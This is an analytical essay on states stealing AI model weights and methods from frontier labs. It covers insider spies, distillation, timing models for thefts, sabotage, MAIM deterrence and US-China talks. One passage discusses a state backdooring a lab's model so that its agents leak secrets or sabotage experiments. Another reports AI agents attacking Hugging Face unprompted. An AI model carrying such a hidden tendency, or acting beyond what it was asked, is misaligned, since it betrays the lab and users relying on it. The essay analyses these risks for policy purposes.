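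Monitoring what people do on the lab's own systems could be more useful. Ding uploaded Google's files for almost a year, and a system that read the files as well as counting them might have recognised what he was taking. Alfozan's alleged question to an OpenAI tool about meeting rooms would mean little by itself, but software could have connected it with his visits to the executive room.

False alarms also limit this monitoring. If a lab has 10,000 employees and its software wrongly flags each of them once every 1,000 working days, its security team gets ten false alarms a day. AI could investigate many of these before a person sees them. But no lab appears to have published how many insiders its monitoring catches or how many honest employees it flags, so any claim that the monitoring works would be a guess.

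### What happens to insiders when AI does the research?

Automated research would reduce the number of people worth recruiting as spies. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a one in 4,300 chance of working for a particular state, the rate used earlier to illustrate Coxon's claim. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one is a spy is about 21 per cent. If AI agents take over most of the work and only 30 people keep their access, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. The state would then concentrate on those 30, so the actual chance would fall by less than this.

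The remaining staff may also each know more. A researcher who supervises hundreds of agents could see the results of work that now takes several teams. Compartmentalisation would then protect the lab less, and a state might learn a whole method from one recruit.

The agents themselves would need access to code, experiments and perhaps weights. They have no debts a government can exploit or relatives it can threaten, and a lab can record everything they do, which it can't do with its employees. But someone who takes over the account that controls an agent can use the agent's access. In one of the criminal cases Anthropic described, an attacker stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks. In an automated lab, a similar key might give an attacker access to the research.

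A state could also tamper with the model that the agents run on, such as by giving it a hidden tendency to leak secrets or sabotage experiments. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so one successful change would affect all of them, whereas recruiting one employee does not compromise the others. If the model also helps to train its successor, the change might carry over. The state would have to gain access to the model or its training data before the lab started relying on the model.

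In the example above, let *t* be the chance that a state has tampered with the model. The chance that it has either a human spy or a corrupted model is

1 − (1 − 1/4,300)^30 × (1 − *t*).

If *t* is 5 per cent, this comes to about 5.7 per cent, well below the original 21 per cent. Automation would leave the lab worse off only if *t* were above roughly 20 per cent. Nobody knows *t*, and a lab that can't inspect its models well enough to find hidden behaviour has no good way to estimate it.

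### Which side gains more?

States will probably gain more from better AI than labs do over the next year or two, mainly through network intrusion. AI can replace scarce hackers and analysts immediately, while much of a lab's strongest security depends on chips, buildings and people that AI can't deliver quickly. Labs have the best models first and can use them to find flaws in their own software. That could make some of the unpublished flaws that states have collected useless, but only if the labs fix what they find. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours, which few large companies can do routinely.

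The advantage is much smaller for human spies. Suppose a state starts at the end of 2026 and must succeed by the end of 2027. If AI halves the time for an intrusion that would have taken a year, the state gets in by mid-2027, six months early. If AI takes three months off a two-year placement, the spy arrives in September 2028, nine months late. Better AI therefore makes hacking more attractive than placing agents when time is short. A state with one willing insider could also combine that person's access with AI that does the technical work.

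Two kinds of test would make both judgements firmer. AISI plans harder ranges, and a lab could go further by running its strongest model, with safeguards off, against a copy of its own network while its security team tries to catch it. For recruitment, a lab could repeat MITRE's experiment with fake recruiters, have AI write half of the messages, and compare how many people reply to each kind and how many report the contact.

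## How long does a stolen model or method stay useful?

A copied AI model is already a finished product, whereas stolen centrifuge designs and chip processes took years to become useful because the thief still had to build factories. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto drew the same contrast with chipmaking and said AI innovations "can be repurposed pretty rapidly". But a stolen model goes out of date quickly, because the lab it was stolen from is already working on the next one.

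### What does a thief need besides the files?

The number of chips a thief needs depends on what the stolen model is for. An intelligence agency that wants it to find software flaws or sort intercepted messages needs relatively few. Catching up in AI research takes far more, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, says that AI labs use most of their computing power for experiments.

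In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading lab in mid-2027 uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its best model and 25 per cent for experiments. A thief with half as much computing power, divided the same way, could run 125,000 copies but only half as many experiments. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a state could run many copies of a stolen model as researchers and still make slow progress, because it would lack the computing power to test their ideas.

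The thief also needs software that suits its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so moving a model onto them could take a long time. The thief's engineers would have to work out how the lab split the model across its chips and which tools the model was connected to, and some of this is tacit knowledge. Electricity is unlikely to hold China back, but a smaller state might need a new power supply as well as a data centre.

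Nobody has published a measurement of how long this would take. The calculations below assume two months, which is a guess for a state that already has the chips and engineers.

### How large is the gap that a theft would close?

The best available measure of how long a stolen model or method stays useful is the lag between the leading closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, and the best open-weight models. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this lag, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the lag in hacking skills.

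| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 months on short tasks, up to 7 on simulated networks | AISI |
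| The same, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures suggest roughly how long a stolen model gives a state an advantage. If anyone can download an equally good model four to seven months after the stolen model's release, a state that steals the model on release day and needs two months to get it running has an advantage for two to five months. If the state steals it three months before release, the advantage lasts five to eight months.

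The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances.

Computing power is harder to compare. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that puts the total processing power of the chips Huawei makes at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

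Anthropic is campaigning for tighter restrictions, and Chinese companies use more than Huawei's chips. They also rent American chips in foreign data centres and obtain smuggled ones. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A tenfold disadvantage is therefore plausible for individual Chinese labs, but the national gap is less certain.

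Despite this disadvantage, Chinese labs have stayed within about a year of the leaders. If that gap stays roughly constant, they are advancing about as fast as the leaders. They have kept up partly by learning from models that American companies release. Keeping up could become harder once the leaders use AI to do most of their research, especially if they keep their best models to themselves. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in abilities even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

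### What is a theft worth after a year?

Suppose a rival is 4 months behind the leader, measured in months of the leader's progress. It steals the leader's newest model and needs 2 months to put it to use. The leader keeps improving during those months, so the rival is 2 months behind when the copy starts working, instead of the 4 months it would have been without the theft.

From then on, suppose automated research lets the leader pull away. Let *g* be the gap on the day the copy starts working, *r* the rival's pace as a fraction of the leader's, and *t* the number of months since that day. Then

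gap = *g* + (1 − *r*)*t*.

If the rival advances at half the leader's pace, it is 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 months behind after a year. Without the theft it would be 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 months behind. The theft has saved it 2 months, the same as on the first day.

If the stolen model speeds up the rival's own research to 0.7 of the leader's pace, the rival still falls behind, but more slowly. After a year the gap is 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.6 months. That is 4.4 months less than it would have been without the theft, and the difference grows by 0.2 months each month.

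These gaps measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on the rival's own speed. A rival that is 8 months behind and moves at half the leader's pace needs 16 months to reach that level, compared with 20 if it had stolen nothing. At 0.7 of the leader's pace, it needs 8.

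The leader may also accelerate. Suppose its pace doubles on the day the copy starts working, while the rival's pace does not change. The table measures progress in months at the leader's old pace, and the last column converts the gap into calendar time.

| Rival | Gap after a year, leader's pace unchanged | Gap after a year, leader's pace doubled | The doubled-pace gap in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
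| No theft, half the leader's old pace | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| Theft, half the leader's old pace | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Theft, 0.7 of the leader's old pace | 5.6 | 17.6 | 8.8 |

At the doubled pace, the leader makes two months' worth of progress in one month, so the two months that the theft saved amount to only one month of calendar time.

How long a stolen model or method stays useful depends mostly on whether it speeds up the rival's AI progress. A model that can't help much with AI research gives the rival a one-time gain that soon matters little. An automated researcher could speed up the rival's progress if the rival has enough chips to run the experiments. Even then, the leader will soon be using better automated researchers than the stolen one, so the rival may have to steal again to keep up.

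### Why do stolen methods age differently?

A stolen model stays as good as it was when it was stolen, unless the thief can improve it. A stolen method may still be useful after the lab retires the model it developed the method for. The method gives the thief an advantage until the thief would have learned it anyway, either from a publication or through its own research.

Other developers have often caught up with leading models within a year or so. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight developers took over a year to match GPT-4. Four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced the first really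 capable open-weight equivalent.

Suppose a lab invents a method in January and releases a model that uses it in July, and competitors work out the method by November. A spy saves his country nine months by passing the method on in February, but only four by passing it on in July. A training run might then take another three months, and engineers may have to try the method several times before it works. A method is therefore worth most to a state that has a source in the lab before the method is finished.

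Better methods can also partly offset a shortage of chips. If they halve the computing power needed every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, seven months of unpublished methods are equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much computing power. Offsetting a tenfold shortage would take about 27 months of unpublished methods. Aschenbrenner's claim that stolen insights could be equivalent to having ten times as much computing power therefore fits his assumption that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. His figure is too high for a lead of a few months, although leaks may be one reason the lead is so small.

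Automated research would change these figures. If a lab's methods improved ten times as fast, it could make what is now 27 months of progress in under three months. A spy's monthly report would be worth much more but go out of date much faster.

### Why does China still trail in *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* gives the best-known account of what might happen after a theft. In its scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its best lab is about six months behind the leading American one. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed at which the American lab improves its algorithms. With the help of an insider's administrator access, the thieves copy the files in under two hours. The lab notices and tells the White House, which strengthens the lab's security.

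By August, the Chinese lab is using Agent-2 and has trained it further, but it is progressing at only half the American lab's pace, mainly because it is short of chips. China has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the American lab has 20 per cent, and all American companies together have 70 per cent.

China is two months behind at this point. The American lab's algorithms are improving 10 times as fast in June as human researchers could manage, and 25 times as fast in August. At those rates, a two-month gap equals roughly 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

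In *Security Forecast*, which explains the assumptions about security, Dean (2025) expects the American government to discover the theft within a month and then help the lab protect itself. He estimates that going from stopping criminals to stopping the most capable states would take about 12 months, even as a top priority. He also assumes that 0.5 per cent of employees with access to important secrets are passing them to China, rising to 1 per cent in 2026. The initial rate is roughly that of the Manhattan Project and more than 20 times the one in 4,300 used earlier to illustrate Coxon's claim.

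One reason to doubt the scenario is that China could try another theft when the lab develops Agent-3. In the scenario, the lab closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres, so copying the larger model would take over three months, but a state with good insiders might find another way. A second success would again bring China level with a recent American model.

*AI 2027* also assumes that AI progress depends heavily on chips. In its scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet they only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, partly because experiments take so much computing power. A stolen model would speed up the rival more than in the scenario if clever researchers could get by with fewer experiments, and less if experiments matter even more than assumed.

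The evidence for the theft is expert judgement. Dean drew partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, whose attendees probably worry about such thefts more than most people do. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also has China steal Agent-2 while more than six months behind, but it takes the idea from the earlier scenario without testing it. The scenario's starting gap of six months is close to the measured lags, so that part has held up better.

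### Can distillation replace theft?

A rival may be able to copy much of a model's ability as a customer, by training its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, which relays Anthropic's figures. MiniMax switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours of their release.

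OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave no comparable figures. None of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the accused companies' models improved.

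Experiments with open models suggest that distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, though less of it to very small models. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (learned numbers) at a time, with smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

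Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens of text, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A developer would still have to do much of the trial-and-error training. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than on unfamiliar work.

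Moonshot's Kimi K3 may illustrate these limits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found the model much worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may help explain this. One possible reason is that American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer useful answers to copy. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader.

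The main limit of distillation is that it can't reproduce a model the lab hasn't released. If companies keep their best systems for internal research, a state would have to steal the weights or methods, or wait. Theft would also become more valuable if American companies stopped distillation. Anthropic thinks that stopping distillation and tightening chip controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

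With a 12-month lead, a theft that took 2 months to put to use would initially save the rival 10 months, compared with 2 months in the earlier example. A chip shortage would limit what the rival could do next, but the rival would still have a much stronger reason to steal. Better protection against distillation therefore makes protecting the weights more important.

### Should a state steal early or wait?

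A state usually does best to steal methods early and often, since a theft may leave no trace and one method can improve several generations of models. Each delivery still puts the spy at some risk, so a cautious agency might ask only for methods its own engineers can use.

Deciding when to steal weights is harder. In *AI 2027*, Chinese officials think they can steal an American lab's weights "perhaps only once", because the lab will notice and improve its security. In mid-2026 they could take Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent. If they wait about eight months, they could take Agent-2, which triples the pace of the American lab's algorithmic progress, but by then the lab's security might keep them out.

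Suppose China can try to steal Agent-1 now or Agent-2 in eight months, could use either model immediately and get its full benefit, and has 18 months until the deadline D. Stealing Agent-1 now would give 0.5 × 18 = 9 extra months of progress. Stealing Agent-2 with 10 months left would give 2 × 10 = 20. Waiting is better if the chance of success in eight months will be more than 9/20, or 45 per cent, of what it is now, which is true if the chance of losing access is below about 9.5 per cent a month.

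If the deadline is only 12 months away, stealing now gives 6 extra months and waiting gives 8. Waiting is then better only if the chance of success stays above 75 per cent of its present level, so a risk of more than about 3.5 per cent a month makes waiting a mistake. A shortage of chips also weakens the case for waiting, because China would get less than the full benefit of the better model.

A state may be able to steal from the same lab more than once. Google failed to notice Ding's uploads for about 19 months, and a lab that discovers one theft may not find every route the thief could use. A state that expects to get in again has little reason to save its first attempt for a better model. It also has a reason to act soon if it expects the lab to move its weights to a few closely guarded servers within a year.

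An insider can help a state time a theft, because outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists. In *AI 2027*, China's spies know about Agent-2 before the public does. But using an insider to steal the weights could expose that person and end a steady supply of methods. A state with only one good source may therefore prefer to wait to steal weights until the lab has a model that could greatly speed up the state's own research and the state has the chips to run it.

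## Can a state that mobilises late still change the outcome?

A government that decides at the end of 2026 to make AI a top priority may have only a year or two before the earliest forecast dates for automated AI research. It would struggle to steal enough in that time to catch up. But it could still try to slow the leader down or negotiate limits for both sides.

### The case that it is too late

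The argument that late mobilisation is futile has four steps.

1. A state that starts late needs years to get usable access to a lab.
2. The decisive period, in which automated research settles who leads, will last a year or two at most.
3. Whoever leads at the end of that period keeps the lead permanently.
4. A state without access has no other way to change who leads.

These steps combine common claims from different authors. Aschenbrenner supports the third in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will give its owner "a decisive military advantage". A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that China could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power" in this way. But Aschenbrenner rejects the conclusion, because he thinks weak security at the labs would let China compete even if it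 mobilised late.

Like the earlier argument that speed protects the labs, the first step holds for a state that has to place its own people in a lab, but not for one that finds a willing employee there.

Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the next three to five years "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important". If he is right, the window closes between late 2029 and late 2031, and a two-year placement that starts now would end at least a year before then. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Jackson (2026) also doubts that one short race will settle the matter. He argues that a country's gains from AI depend partly on how well it copes with accidents and misuse. Still, if automated research speeds up very quickly, the first few months of Amodei's window could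 determine what happens in the rest of it.

The claim that a leader's advantage would be permanent is the hardest step to defend. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent would stop mattering. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A leader in AI might gain a larger advantage, but with a lead of about seven months, it would have little time to turn that advantage into something its rival could not resist, and it would have to be willing to use it before the rival had similar systems.

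### What could a late starter still do?

The fourth step overlooks several options. The lead times below are rough estimates.

| Option | Lead time | What the state needs | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use access built up for other purposes | Days to months | Agents or hacked systems already near a lab or its suppliers | Weights, methods or warning of a rival's progress |
| Make offers to lab staff | Weeks to months | Someone to make the approach, and money or another hold over the employee | A supply of methods |
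| Carry out one large theft | 1 to 2 years, including time to get the model running | An insider or skilled hackers, and chips | A one-time advance |
| Sabotage data centres or training runs | Weeks to about 18 months | Agents, hackers or weapons within reach | Delay |
| Start a crash programme at home | Several years if it needs new chips | Engineers, money and electricity | Independence from stolen models |
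| Negotiate a slower pace | Months for talks, longer for limits that anyone can check | Something the rival wants | A later deadline for everyone |

A state that comes late to AI may already have access to useful networks. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds attack. The hackers had entered SolarWinds' network by September 2019 and began sending out infected updates the following spring. About 18,000 customers installed one, but the hackers went on to exploit only nine US government agencies and about 100 companies. If Russia had become interested in one of the other customers, it could have started work there within days. But such access only helps against an AI lab if the lab uses the compromised product, and access to an office network may not lead to the model's weights.

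States can also recruit staff quickly. American prosecutors say a Saudi official met Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, in Washington in May 2015. Within about a week of returning to San Francisco, Alzabarah began looking up private data on thousands of users. He left for Saudi Arabia in December, the day after his managers confronted him. The same official gave a second employee, Ahmad Abouammo, a luxury watch and at least $300,000. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

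Many employees of AI labs are too rich to be tempted by $300,000, so a state might appeal to their patriotism or put pressure on their relatives. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. The people behind the campaign flew his elderly father in from China to persuade him. The former official stayed in the United States, and nobody had asked him to spy, so the case shows that China uses families to apply pressure, but not that it can recruit a researcher that way.

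A state that mobilises late would barely have time for a single large theft. Suppose it reaches an insider in three months, the theft takes six, and its engineers need two more to get the model running. If it starts at the end of 2026, it would be using the model by the end of November 2027, a month before the earliest deadline considered here. If the theft takes 18 months, it would finish in late 2028. One advantage of starting late is that the state has few long-standing sources to lose if the lab discovers the theft.

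Sabotage has a different purpose. If it delays the leader by δ, the condition for infiltration to matter becomes

S + P < D + δ.

A state that starts at the end of 2026 and needs two years would miss a mid-2028 deadline by about six months. It would be in time if sabotage had delayed the leader by more than that.

A state can carry out physical attacks deep inside a rival's territory. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at distant Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled in by lorry, an operation that President Zelensky said had taken a year and a half to prepare. A state already within range can act faster. In March 2026, Amazon said drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Hackers could attack the power supply instead. American agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure for at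 least five years, apparently so it could disrupt services in a conflict.

Stopping one lab may just put another in the lead. If a state has an independent 60 per cent chance of crippling each of three labs, its chance of crippling all three is 0.6^3, or about 22 per cent. An attack on American soil could also start a war.

A crash programme is the slowest option for a state that lacks chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips, with help from former engineers at the Dutch manufacturer ASML. The prototype took about six years of government-backed work and had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project expected one around 2030. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor in whether China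 caught up.

Renting American chips in foreign data centres, as Chinese companies already do, is quicker. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* calls this a loophole that is hard to close. But if a state ran stolen weights on rented chips, the data centre's owner might find out, and the US government could press the owner to end the state's access.

### Could the threat of sabotage hold everyone back?

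Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that sabotage could stop any state from racing for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

1. A state that builds superintelligence either loses control of it or keeps control. Both outcomes threaten its rivals' survival.
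2. The rivals will therefore disable the project rather than wait for it to succeed.
3. States that expect this will not make an open bid for dominance.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* summarises the possible attacks, which range from hidden tampering with training runs to the physical destruction of infrastructure. It also warns the United States against a crash project of its own, which it predicts would typically lead to "extreme escalation".

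MAIM would help a state that mobilises late, because the state wouldn't have to catch up. It would only have to be able to stop the leader. But it would need to know in time when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. Let V be the date when a bid for dominance starts, *w* the time a rival needs to notice it, and *m* the time it needs to mount an attack. Then the threat works only if

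V + *w* + *m* < D.

Suppose the leader starts automated research six months before the deadline, D. Its rival notices after two months and needs three more to attack, so the attack comes one month before D. If the research goes twice as fast, the leader reaches D in three months and the attack comes two months too late.

Spies would make *w* shorter, so MAIM depends on infiltration that a late starter has not yet achieved. Public information helps somewhat. OpenAI publishes how much of its research its agents can do, and METR reported on progress inside Anthropic. But a lab that wanted to hide a bid for dominance could stop publishing such figures, and outsiders might struggle to distinguish the bid from ordinary progress in automating research.

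In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the proposal, partly on the grounds that threatening to sabotage a rival's project is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this criticism mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is the coercive act.

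RAND's practical objection is harder to answer. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which shares an author with the RAND reply, says the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's drone attack on parked Russian bombers suggests that this may be too strong, but parked bombers are much easier to destroy than many data centres, and Ukraine was already at war with Russia. A government might also doubt that its rival would risk a war over a training run.

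Better security at the labs could also make deterrence less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence, but says that if labs became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the threat would depend entirely on missiles and become dangerously unstable. SL5 would therefore protect a lab's weights while removing the milder ways of enforcing MAIM. A lab at SL3 could keep out criminals, but a major power could still sabotage it and could also steal its weights. The United States would have to choose between a secure lead and a standoff with China, because the two require different levels of security.

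RAND has since suggested a policy that depends less on what a rival can see. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter AI-enabled military forces. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. A state that mobilised late could prepare in the same way, although making itself harder to attack would not give it better AI.

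### How far have states already mobilised?

The last column of the table is inference, because public policy and proven spying operations show what states want and can do, but not how much priority their intelligence services give to AI labs.

| | Documented AI policy | Documented intelligence work | Inference about AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A 2017 plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Theft of industrial technology; long-term access to American infrastructure; a 2017 law requiring citizens and companies to assist intelligence work | Probably already a target, priority unknown |
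| Russia | A national AI strategy since 2019 | SolarWinds; theft of emails from Microsoft's senior leaders, disclosed in 2024; a 1996 law that makes scientific and technical progress a goal of foreign intelligence | Can probably get into suppliers, but has few chips to run stolen models |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | State-backed AI companies; an Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI | Recruitment at Twitter; former American intelligence staff hacked targets for the UAE | Can buy much of what they need openly, but would gain from inside information on deals |

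The Saudi operation at Twitter and the UAE's hacking operations show that a state without a large intelligence service can obtain access quickly by paying people who have it. The Saudis wanted information about critics of their government, and the UAE's hackers targeted activists and rival governments. None of the documented cases in the table was an operation to steal a frontier model.

People suspect China of more than the evidence shows. Outlook Business reports that Amodei said in 2025 he was sure people were trying to steal AI secrets and that "they may be succeeding". Coxon's claim that there are spies in the labs is also a personal judgement.

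More recently, The New York Times reported that American security services suspect a businesswoman who had an affair with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip supplier Nvidia, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, officials believe she was supposed to gather information and possibly push for the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless". Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised company secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the suspicion is correct, China may have been trying to influence chip policy through one well-placed person, which takes far less preparation than infiltrating a lab.

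China's chip policy suggests it hasn't mobilised for a deadline in 2027 or 2028. President Trump has been willing to sell it Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than most chips China can make, but NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. A government that expected the contest to end in 18 months would probably buy every good chip it could get. Beijing may have other reasons for avoiding the H200, such as a fear that Washington could tamper with the chips or stop the supply later. Its spies could also be working to a shorter deadline than its industrial planners.

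Governments can move fast once they decide to. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions react far too slowly to AI, yet the US government gave Anthropic only 90 minutes before imposing export controls on its models in June 2026. By then, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company reportedly had half a dozen engineers working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations. A state has this kind of power only over companies on its own territory, so China could take over a Chinese lab in a day but can't order an American lab to give it access.

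### Would a slowdown help the spies or the labs?

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a general slowdown was unlikely, because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic countries stopped. But in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk if the labs used it for safety work. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

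Trump opposes slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." His former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

A slowdown would also give spies more time. If a one-year slowdown moved D from mid-2028 to mid-2029, a spy who needed two years from the end of 2026 would arrive six months early instead of six months late. China would also have more time to catch up by legal means. Suppose China is 6.5 months behind, the lag that 80,000 Hours reports, and the United States halves its pace while China continues at full speed. China would then catch up in 13 months. It would take longer if China has kept up partly by copying American models, since there would be less to copy.

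But faster progress also increases the value of what a spy can steal. If time horizons grow eightfold a year, a model stolen two years from now would have 64 times today's horizon. At half that pace, horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the stolen model would have eight times today's horizon. The lab's security might be equally weak in both cases.

A slowdown would also give the labs time to improve that security. If Nevo's sprint began at the end of 2026, it would finish too late for a deadline in mid-2028. A one-year slowdown would let the fastest version finish six months early, although the slowest would still be six months late.

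The extra year helps the slower kinds of infiltration most. A volunteer or a hacking team that needs six months would meet either deadline, but better security could stop some of these faster routes too. A slowdown therefore probably favours the labs if they use it to secure themselves, starting with the measures that take only a year. If they leave their security as it is, the spies gain more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's plan includes stronger safeguards against model theft, along with tighter chip controls.

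Under his plan, outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to each lab so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. This arrangement would itself need protecting, because a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit evaluators just as it would employees. An evaluator who moved between labs might also know the secrets of more than one.

Amodei wants America to slow down while widening its lead over China. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called this contradictory in remarks to the state-run Global Times, which Sputnik reprinted. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, makes a related criticism using a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's scenarios, the leader pauses and the state behind it sprints to take advantage. This situation ends when the second state comes to see a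 catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting off its chips doesn't end it. If the model is right, evidence of dangerous AI behaviour could do more than export controls to make China accept a slowdown.

### What can the US-China dialogue change?

When they met in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, which were reported to be due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that a summit in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue.

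Neither government has announced a limit on the pace of AI or on spying, so the dialogue hasn't yet changed D for anyone. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place.

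A limit would also be hard to check. Amodei's plan has four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. For a speed limit on self-improving AI, his model is the Cold War arms treaties. But The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Unless both countries admitted inspectors, each would have to rely on its spies to detect cheating. An agreement to slow down could therefore give both governments a stronger reason to infiltrate each other's labs.

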